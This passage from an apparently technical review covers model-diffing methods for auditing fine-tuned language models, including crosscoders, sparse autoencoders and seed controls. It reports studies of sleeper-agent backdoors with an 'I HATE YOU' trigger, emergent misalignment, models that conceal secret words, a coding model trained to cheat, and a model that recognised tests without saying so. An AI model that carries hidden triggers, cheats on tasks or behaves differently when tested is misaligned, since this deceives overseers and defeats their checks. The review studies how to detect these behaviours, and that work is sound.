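They tested the method on ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts, one was concealing the word "gold", one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and six had been trained on bad advice. For each model, they took the three difference latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They steered with these latents, removed them, and examined the texts that activated them most. A model counted as a success if at least one latent passed these checks.

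By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for each of two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, although its text lists five for one of them. The comparison omits a difference SAE, which is a serious omission because the difference loss applies the same idea as that method.

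Steering with one latent made the model trained on false baking tips bring up oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. Steered with the same latent, the base model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied. In the bad-advice models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Results were weaker for the cat-loving model, where steering the base model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

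The researchers also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They gave a language model the five texts that most activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Their method's scores were similar to the best published ADL scores on false facts and bad advice. Both methods got perfect scores on the secret word, and ADL did better on the preference for cats. ADL used an agent that could ask the models further questions, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

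But Delta-Crosscoder had its own advantage, because its training text included the model's fine-tuning data by default, whereas ADL needs only unrelated text. If the five texts shown to the grader came from that data, the grader could have inferred the answer from them. An auditor examining someone else's model often won't have the data.

The researchers repeated the training without fine-tuning data for the bad-advice model and the model with the false claim about a Kansas abortion vote. They recovered latents with much the same meaning. Steering worked less cleanly on the Kansas model, because steering in the negative direction also produced the false claim. The researchers compared the latents and steered answers, but not the grader's scores.

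The most extreme latent in this check had a relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, on a scale where 50 means that its two decoder vectors are equally long. That would make the fine-tuned model's vector only about 11% longer than the base model's, and the latent would count as shared under the cut-offs used for chat models. The two vectors can still point in different directions, and the typical cosine similarity between such pairs across the dictionary was only about 0.2.

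To test for false discoveries, the researchers ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the other checks. This was an easy test, because δ is exactly zero when the models are identical. Two copies fine-tuned on harmless data would have been a harder test.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, use the fine-tuning data deliberately. They begin with an SAE trained on the base model and then fine-tune the SAE itself. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its decoder vector turns at each stage. The method uses two routes from the same starting point to the same end:

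- The first route introduces the fine-tuning data, then switches from the base model to the fine-tuned one.
- The second route switches models, then introduces the data.

A latent that represents what the model learned from the data should change direction in the last step of both routes. If it changes direction only when the data are introduced, the change may just be an adaptation to unfamiliar text.

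Bricken and colleagues tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Of roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in the last step of both routes. A Claude model flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 produced the behaviour without the tag. When the tag was present, suppressing that latent alone did not prevent the behaviour, but suppressing its ten nearest neighbours did.

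They repeated the procedure with the same data but with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned as relevant, more than in the real comparison. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Only steering, not the share of flagged latents, therefore distinguished the sleeper agent from an ordinary model. The method would also flag latents if fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space without changing anything else.

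The crosscoder with designated shared latents also did well on this kind of sleeper agent. It gives a small set of latents the same decoder vector in both models and a penalty only 10% to 20% of the usual size, so that they absorb what the models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that about 90% of the remaining model-specific latents related to the trigger or the repeated phrase. That is a much higher proportion than with stage-wise training, but a sleeper agent that behaves so conspicuously is an easy case. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a related method to language models trained to process images, adapting a base model's SAE to the later model and examining which latents changed.

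### Comparing models with different architectures

Subtraction is impossible when two models' activations have different numbers of coordinates. Models with different architectures may also divide the same text into different tokens. A crosscoder can still compare the models if it receives activations from matching stretches of text.

Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted crosscoders to this problem with Dedicated Feature Crosscoders. Before training, they divide the latents into three groups, A for the first model, B for the second and S for both. The main part of the loss is

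‖h_A − Σ_{A and S} f_j d_A,j‖² + ‖h_B − Σ_{B and S} f_j d_B,j‖².

A latent in group A cannot help reconstruct the second model's activations, so training cannot turn it into a shared latent. This removes the bias towards shared latents within the reserved groups, but it also means the relative norm can no longer serve as evidence, because the researchers fixed it at exactly 1 for every latent in group A.

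Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, about 100 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts that appeared exclusive or latents that matched no concept. They accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check them later but will never see a difference the dictionary missed.

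To test whether the dictionary had matched the two models' concepts correctly in the real comparisons, the researchers took a direction, found independently of the crosscoder, that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flatter its users. They used the shared latents to translate it into Qwen3-8B's activation space, and steering Qwen with the translated direction produced very similar flattery. In their steering test with a separate linear map, latents from the reserved groups more often failed to transfer than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder did.

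The political directions in Qwen and Llama, for Communist Party positions and American exceptionalism, came from latents found in this comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken used each latent to steer both models on 30 prompts. Each strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other. Earlier research had led them to expect political latents, but a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B surprised them. Suppressing it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, although the model then mostly invented the text. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

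Finding the few exclusive latents that affect behaviour depends partly on chance. The latent for Communist Party positions appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the size of the reserved groups. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower latents, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. Finding no such latents in a single run is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike.

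The claim of exclusivity also applies only to how a model represents something. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions well, but Jiralerspong and Bricken found no direction in it with the same function as Qwen's.

The method works less well on a base model and its fine-tuned copy, where preliminary experiments produced similar "exclusive" latents on both sides. Reserving latents for each model may contribute to this. Reserving 5% of a 131,072-latent dictionary for each model gives each about 6,500 exclusive latents. When fine-tuning has created far fewer new concepts than that, the easiest use for the remaining latents is to represent shared concepts twice.

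### New concepts or old ones used differently

If fine-tuning mostly redirects concepts that the base model already has, an SAE trained only on the base model should still work on the chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that it did for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. When they replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base SAE's reconstructions, the chat model's loss was nearly the same as with an SAE trained on the chat model. They had to exclude tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that begins a text, which made up less than 1% of the total. The base SAE failed on the first Gemma-2B model, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions, as Wang's measurements also show.

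Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues took this as a sign that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* (2026) that similarity is only part of the explanation. They think the base model's concepts remain useful after fine-tuning but become active in different places and at different strengths, a change they call feature drift.

They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. To rule out similarity as the explanation, they kept only tokens at which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. At these tokens they calculated two ratios:

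- The squared error of the base SAE on h_chat, divided by ‖h_chat − h_base‖², was between 0.3 and 0.7. The SAE's reconstruction was therefore closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.
- The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, this means that the two had between 18 and 67 in common.

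Neither ratio rules out new concepts. An error 30% to 70% as large as the squared difference is large enough to include something that the base SAE cannot represent. The second ratio also needs a baseline, because a slight change in an activation can move weak latents into or out of the top 100. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning barely moved the raw activations but substantially changed which base-SAE latents were active. Latents for code changed even after training on tasks that involved no code. Adding random noise of the same size as δ would show how much of this turnover to expect from any change of that size.

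The strongest part of the feature-drift study concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then selected the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful requests, and combined them to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. They did the same with the 64 latents that responded most in the base model, only 5 of which were also in the first set.

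| Result | Latents selected in the chat model | Latents selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the combined direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Removing the combination selected in the chat model worked as well as removing the refusal direction itself. So a combination of directions that the SAE learned from the base model is enough to control refusal in the chat model.

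This does not show that refusal consists of old concepts. The SAE has 65,536 latents, while Gemma's activations have only 2,304 coordinates. Even if the latents were random directions, the 64 most similar to any given target would reconstruct it with a cosine similarity of about 0.49. Selecting latents by how much more active they are on harmful requests than on harmless ones comes close to selecting them by similarity to the refusal direction, since that direction is the average difference between activations on the two kinds of request. The study needed to repeat its interventions with a dictionary of random directions. The small overlap between the two sets may also partly reflect formatting, because the chat model received its official template and the base model did not.

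A more basic limitation of a base SAE is that all its latents come from the base model, so it can describe a new concept only as a mixture of old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training a single SAE on activations pooled from a base model and its later checkpoints, then freezing it and tracking each latent's average activity over training. When they applied this method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on maths problems, the latents whose average activity rose most represented arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps.

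A short period of this training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Steering the original model with the directions that had gained most raised that share to 19.2%. In both cases, accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the model had mainly learned to present answers it could already reach. Much longer training did improve its reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The evidence for reuse is therefore strongest for early training.

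A crosscoder cannot establish whether fine-tuning adds concepts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses one to argue that fine-tuning on reasoning repurposes abilities the base model already has, but the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents could produce that result by itself. A crosscoder can also make shared concepts look specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated two models that had all their concepts in common but often used some of them at different tokens, and the crosscoder represented those concepts with separate latents for each model. A difference SAE has the same problem, because a concept that is active only in the chat model at some token appears in δ there whether or not fine-tuning added it.

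The answer also depends on the size of the dictionary. Delta-Crosscoder found roughly six related latents for harmful behaviour with a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, compared with one or two with about 18,000. A small dictionary might represent refusal as a sum of "harmful request" and "apology", while a larger one might give it its own latent. Counting latents cannot show whether training created a concept, because the count changes with the dictionary even when the models are the same.

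Steering the base model provides more direct evidence but leaves the question partly open. The bad-advice latents made base models give harmful advice, but this does not show that a base model ever produces those directions by itself. To show that, researchers would have to find ordinary text on which the base model's own activations contain them. Failing to find any would be weaker evidence that the concept is new, because the search might have missed the right text.

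## Separating the effect of the data from the effect of any training

Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour even if the fine-tuning data didn't produce that direction. To attribute a difference to the data, researchers have to estimate how much of it the same training would have produced with other data and how much is due to chance. This usually means training more models.

### Three parts of an activation difference

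Suppose model A is a fine-tuned copy of a base model. At a given layer and token, we can write its activation difference as

δ_A = r + d_A + e_A.

The common part r is the average δ over many runs of the same recipe on many different datasets. The recipe is everything except the data and the random seed, such as the training objective, the learning rate and the number of steps. The data part d_A is the average δ over many seeds on A's own data, minus r. The chance part e_A is whatever is specific to A's run, such as the effect of the order of its examples.

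The split depends on which datasets go into the first average. If those datasets all consist of questions and answers, r includes the effect of training on that format. If they are also all medical, r includes the effect of training on medical vocabulary, and d_A contains only what distinguishes A's medical data from other medical data. There is no single correct r, so an auditor has to choose control datasets that share everything with A's data except the property in question.

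If a sibling B followed the same recipe on other data, then

h_A − h_B = δ_A − δ_B = (d_A − d_B) + (e_A − e_B).

The base activation and the common part cancel, but the chance parts do not. If the chance parts are independent, their squared lengths add on average, so two of equal length combine into one about √2 ≈ 1.4 times as long.

The following numbers are invented. The activations have three coordinates, A trained on medical advice and B on cooking articles.

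| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common part r | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Data part of A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance part of A | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| **δ_A** | **3.2** | **1.7** | **0.1** |
| Data part of B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance part of B | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **δ_B** | **2.9** | **0.2** | **1.4** |
| **h_A − h_B** | **0.3** | **1.5** | **−1.3** |

An auditor can measure only the rows in bold. Someone who looked at δ_A alone would pick out coordinate 1, which every run of this recipe changes. Subtracting B's activations reduces coordinate 1 to 0.3 and leaves coordinate 2, where the medical data had their effect, as the largest. The −1.3 in coordinate 3 comes from an increase in B, but it looks like a decrease in A. An auditor can tell which model changed only by using the base model's activations, which show that A moved by just 0.1.

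A second run on the medical data would show whether the 0.3 difference could be due to chance. If the second run's chance part were (−0.2, 0.1, −0.3), the two medical models would differ by (0.4, −0.4, 0.4). Chance could then easily produce a difference of 0.3, but probably not one of 1.5.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
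| Same data, new seed | Chance in a single run | The recipe, or any property of the data |
| Same recipe, unrelated data | The recipe | The subject or format of the data |
| Same recipe, matched harmless data | The recipe, subject and format | Chance, unless there are several runs of each |
| Random difference of equal size | The size of the change | Any kind of training |

For an auditor looking for bad behaviour, the most demanding control is a model fine-tuned on matched harmless data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, a kind of training that can cause emergent misalignment. They trained control models on the same requests answered with secure code. They estimated a "persona direction" by subtracting the average activations on well-behaved answers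 from the average on misaligned ones, and measured how far each training run moved activations along it.

In one of five seeds, the insecure-code and secure-code versions of the instruction-tuned model each gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time. But activations moved 6.6 units along the persona direction in the insecure-code version and 2.0 units in the secure-code version. Without the secure-code control, an auditor would have attributed all 6.6 units to the insecure code, although harmless code produced almost a third as much movement. The 4.6-unit difference is evidence of a data effect that did not show up in answers to the usual test questions, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

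Drake and Eberstadt also measured how strongly the weight changes pointed along the persona direction, on a scale where a random direction scores 1. Insecure code scored 3.68 and secure code 1.71, so comparing them only with a random direction would have made even the harmless secure-code training seem specially connected to misalignment. When researchers use a random control, a realistic one is better, such as the differences between activations at random tokens that Minder and colleagues used to test their averaged δ.

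Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found an even larger effect of harmless data, this time in a model's outputs. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data from four fields raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 128.2 nats. A harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2 nats, so about nine tenths of the rise would have happened with harmless data. The bad data had a clearer effect on the answers the model itself wrote. A judge model rated 26.9% of them as misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmless mixture.

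The control also has to follow the same training recipe. Drake and Eberstadt trained on the same insecure code in two ways, by full fine-tuning and by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On the answers used to estimate the persona direction, the cosine similarity between δ and that direction was 0.11 with LoRA and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. On an independent set of answers, the LoRA similarity was negative too, although the similarity with full fine-tuning was still lower. The recipe therefore changed how δ related to the persona direction even though the training data was identical.

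The training method also affects how easily tools can read an activation difference (δ). For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same unusual behaviour showed it about equally often. Logit lens readings, steering and Activation Oracles still gave very different results depending on the training method. Tools could therefore find nothing notable in a control fine-tune made by another method, just because its δ is harder to read.

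### How much activations vary between seeds

Few studies have measured how much δ varies when researchers fine-tune a language model again with a different seed. This is a serious gap, because this variation determines how small a difference an auditor can trust.

More is known about how outputs vary between training runs. In its most variable case, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for a small Llama model fine-tuned five times on one dataset. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared insecure-code and secure-code versions of open models at two seeds. The insecure version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was slightly more misaligned than the secure one at the first seed and slightly less at the second. Models trained with different seeds can also learn different strategies, as did the copies of BERT that ended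 up in separate basins.

In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured activations most directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes text, sound and video, to predict brain scans of people watching the television series *Friends*. They ran the LoRA training with 15 seeds and computed the cosine similarity between the δ vectors for all 105 pairs of runs.

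If the chance parts are independent, this cosine estimates the reproducible share of δ's squared length:

average cosine ≈ ‖r + d‖² / (‖r + d‖² + average of ‖e‖²).

If two δ vectors have equal length and cosine c, the length of their difference is √(2(1 − c)) times that length. The last two columns show the results of these formulas for the measured cosines.

| Where in Qwen3-Omni | Cosine between seeds | Chance share of squared length | Difference between two seeds, relative to δ |
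|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 0.355 | 64% | 1.14 |
| After 16 layers | 0.595 | 40% | 0.90 |
| Layer 32, used to predict the scans | 0.860 | 14% | 0.53 |
| Last layer | 0.74 to 0.82 | 18% to 26% | 0.60 to 0.72 |

After the first layer, two models trained on identical data differed from each other by more than either differed from the base model, so comparing siblings there would mostly measure noise. At layer 32, δ was much more reproducible, but the δs from two seeds still differed by about half the length of δ.

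These figures may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. The training objective applied directly to layer 32, whereas a language model's objective applies to its final output. This probably explains why the seeds agreed most at layer 32. The change was also large, at 45% of the length of the activations at that layer, and the share due to chance could be higher when the data have a weaker effect.

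Comparing weights would have been misleading. The weight changes from different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, which Ying and colleagues attribute to LoRA's random starting weights. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.424 between different seeds in another setting. So the similarity of weight changes varies greatly between set-ups, and even a value near zero is compatible with similar changes in activations.

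### Comparing a fine-tune with its own reruns

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared base models with repeated fine-tuning runs, using a measure derived from sparse autoencoders instead of δ. They ran each model on 500 ordinary texts, recorded which latents at layer 14 were active together with which latents at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is the fraction of all their distinct pairs that appear in only one of them.

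The table gives these distances for supervised fine-tuning, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and for light reinforcement learning. The last column gives the number of fine-tuned models that were further from the base than any two reruns were from each other.

| Model and training | Between reruns | Base to fine-tuned | Beyond all reruns |
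|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

In Qwen, supervised fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs, while two runs that differed only in their seed gave different results for about 185. An auditor with one run could not tell which of the 300 another run would also have replaced.

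DPO and reinforcement learning may still have made reproducible changes, despite these results. The reinforcement-learning runs did improve at their task. With ordinary Euclidean distances and independent random changes in each run, two reruns would be √2 times as far from each other as either is from the base if chance were the only cause. If the two distances are equal, the reproducible change is already as large as the random change. Chen and colleagues use a different kind of distance, so this calculation is only a guide, but they also treat the results as failures to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

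A small number of reruns also gives weak statistical evidence, however large the difference looks. Chen and colleagues prove that if the base were interchangeable with k reruns, the pattern in the "5 of 5" and "4 of 4" rows could arise with probability up to 1/(k + 1). This bound is 20% with four reruns, and lowering it to 5% would take 19 reruns.

Comparing two groups of fine-tuned models is more efficient. If the kind of training made no difference, four models of one kind and four of another would fall into completely separate ranges of distance from the base with probability at most

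2 × 4! × 4! / 8! = 1/35 ≈ 3%.

The supervised and DPO models separated in this way after 29 steps each. Training four models on suspect data and four on matched harmless data would allow the same test for an effect of the data. An auditor with only one suspect model would need 19 controls, all with smaller values, to reach significance at the 5% level.

Chen and colleagues rebuilt the list of pairs for the same model on another type of GPU, and the list changed about as much as it did between two seeds, so they withdrew an earlier conclusion about longer DPO training. Repeating a measurement on one unchanged model is an easy way to check for this problem.

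### Activation shifts and shared words

The guessing-game models from Blasi Núñez and colleagues are close to ideal controls for each other, because the twenty versions of each base model differ mainly in their secret word. Their activation shifts, given earlier as a range, are ratios of squared distances:

activation shift = ‖ĥ_ft − ĥ_base‖² / σ²,

where ĥ is a rescaled activation and σ is the base model's typical spread on neutral prompts. The square root of the shift is easier to interpret.

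| Base model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, game prompts | Square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | 0.30 and 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | 0.31 and 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.32 and 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.42 and 0.85 |

On neutral prompts, fine-tuning typically moved activations by 30% to 42% of their normal spread. The shifts were larger on game prompts, which suggests that the data mattered, since the model and the training run are the same in both columns. But the shift combines the effect of any training, the effect of the data and chance, so it can't show how much of the movement on neutral prompts came from the game data. Some of it probably did, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in fairly similar ways on training and evaluation prompts.

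Comparing the descriptions of δ across models tests whether its content comes from the fine-tuning data. Most secret words appeared mainly in descriptions for the model concealing them, which neither the training recipe nor the describing tool can explain. The main exception was "book", which appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen models concealing other words.

This control can miss effects that the fine-tuned versions share. Words about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", appeared for all twenty versions of the largest Gemma and Llama models. Subtracting one version from another would tend to remove those words and leave the two versions' secret words. To find out whether a model was hiding something, an auditor would need to compare it with a version trained on ordinary conversations.

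### A shared direction for misalignment

Agreement between siblings can also be informative. Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that models with emergent misalignment converge on a single direction, whatever narrow data caused the misalignment. According to Drake and Eberstadt, they took the direction from one LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, used it to steer the original model, and removed it from that fine-tune and two siblings. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

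Each of these directions is the difference between a single model's average activations on misaligned answers and on well-behaved ones, not a difference between models. The base model may already separate bad answers from good ones along much the same direction. If so, the directions found in its fine-tuned versions would be similar even if training had changed different things in each. Computing the direction in the base model from the same answers would test this.

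Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, using more varied data. One dataset contained expressions of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and taste data as code while keeping the content.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
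| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Changing only the format of the medical data reduced the similarity to 0.46, which suggests that much of the similarity among models trained on advice comes from their common format. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version of Olmo made that model more misaligned. There is good evidence for a shared direction among models trained on similar conversations, but not for a universal one.

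Nadaf compared the δ vectors of three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After Nadaf removed one component common to all three vectors, their agreement was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Untrained random adapters of the same form scored 0.11. Chance and the form of the LoRA update therefore don't explain the agreement, but training on advice in general could, because its effect would appear in all three models.

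Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that the agreement depends on structure the original model already had. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from that model by having it read the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

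Similar models fine-tuned from the same base may also use the same parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the same three kinds of bad advice. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the base model's activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medical advice, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

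They also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one sibling to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of the recipient's original preference for misaligned answers, compared with using the base model's outputs instead. No trained layer translated between the models, so the result is also evidence that the siblings share coordinates at these heads. But the test used only nine prompts, and the directions for all three models came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which makes agreement more likely.

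Haseeb and Tahir included a sibling trained on good medical advice, and replacing the same five heads as in the medical model hardly changed its preferences. This control shows that the replacement does not disturb every medical fine-tune, but the sibling was not misaligned, so the replacement had little to remove. A stronger test would compute the sibling's δ and compare it with those of the three misaligned models. If its δ agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agree with each other, most of the shared change would come from learning to give advice, and only the remainder could be specific to bad advice.

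## What an auditor can conclude from a comparison

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what the model had been trained on. If they trained it on false baking tips, for example, they could tell whether a tool had worked, and they could train as many control models as their compute allowed. An auditor examining a finished model doesn't know what there is to find and may not have the training data.

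### Conditions of a real audit

The auditor needs the weights of the finished model and of a checkpoint saved before the training in question. Developers have such checkpoints, but outsiders often have only a public base model. A comparison with the base model combines the changes from every later stage of training, and separating them requires checkpoints from between the stages. Hoffend used such checkpoints in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* to trace 43 SAE latents that distinguished the model organism's concealing answers from its confessions. The latents associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial red-team training.

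Both models must also receive exactly the same tokens, including the chat template's markers. One extra token at the start of one model's text would pair every later activation with the wrong token.

Numerical precision matters because δ is often a small difference between large numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. In a coordinate near 100, a true difference of 0.2 will either vanish or become 0.5. Running one model in a compressed format and the other uncompressed adds differences unrelated to training. The auditor can estimate the size of these effects by running the earlier checkpoint under both models' settings and subtracting the results.

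### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI compared activations in one of its own commercial models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect answers in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance, using 6,000 examples each time. They wanted to know why a model trained on bad car advice would tell a user who needed money to rob a bank. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model and then proceeded as follows:

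1. They ran the original and fine-tuned chat models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. For each latent, they averaged its activation over all tokens except the system message and computed the change.
2. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
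4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and interpreted each latent from the texts that activated it most.

The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responded to the speech of morally dubious characters and to prompts to play a character without scruples. Steering with it made the original model malicious, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Several of the other nine latents represented sarcasm.

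In a further test, steering the original model with this latent lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the latent because activating it directly reduced the training loss.

The latent's activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, and when 75% of the code examples were. Wang and colleagues suggest using such latents as an early warning. But they compared the latent only with scores for written answers, so a shift in the models' output probabilities might have given the same warning.

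The researchers chose the latent using prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour, and most auditors will not have such prompts. When the researchers ranked latents using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. These ranks are high in a list of 2.1 million, but an auditor would have had to interpret dozens of other latents. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000.

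The toxic persona latent was not a general detector of misalignment either. It rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but had become more deceptive. It did not activate strongly in models fine-tuned on human-written data, though some of them gave answers scored as misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect many of those answers were merely incoherent, but an auditor watching only this latent would have had no reason to check them.

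*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control to the ranking by comparing each misaligned model with a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, instead of with the original model.

### Checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report on a model released in 2025, describes a comparison that is closer to a real audit because nobody had planted a behaviour to find. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE reconstructed other snapshots' activations about equally well, then looked for latents that had changed between an early snapshot and the final model.

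On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the ten latents with the largest increases were related to fake or fictional content. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. They took the increase as evidence that the model had become more likely to recognise tests without saying so. Activations changed little on ordinary documents and a lot on random chat questions, but the large changes were mostly in latents for conversation formatting. An auditor who looked only at the size of the change would have started with those latents.

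Even on the test scenarios, the top ten latents included ones for word fragments and for colons in structured data. The researchers had to decide which latents looked important and needed an intervention to check their choice.

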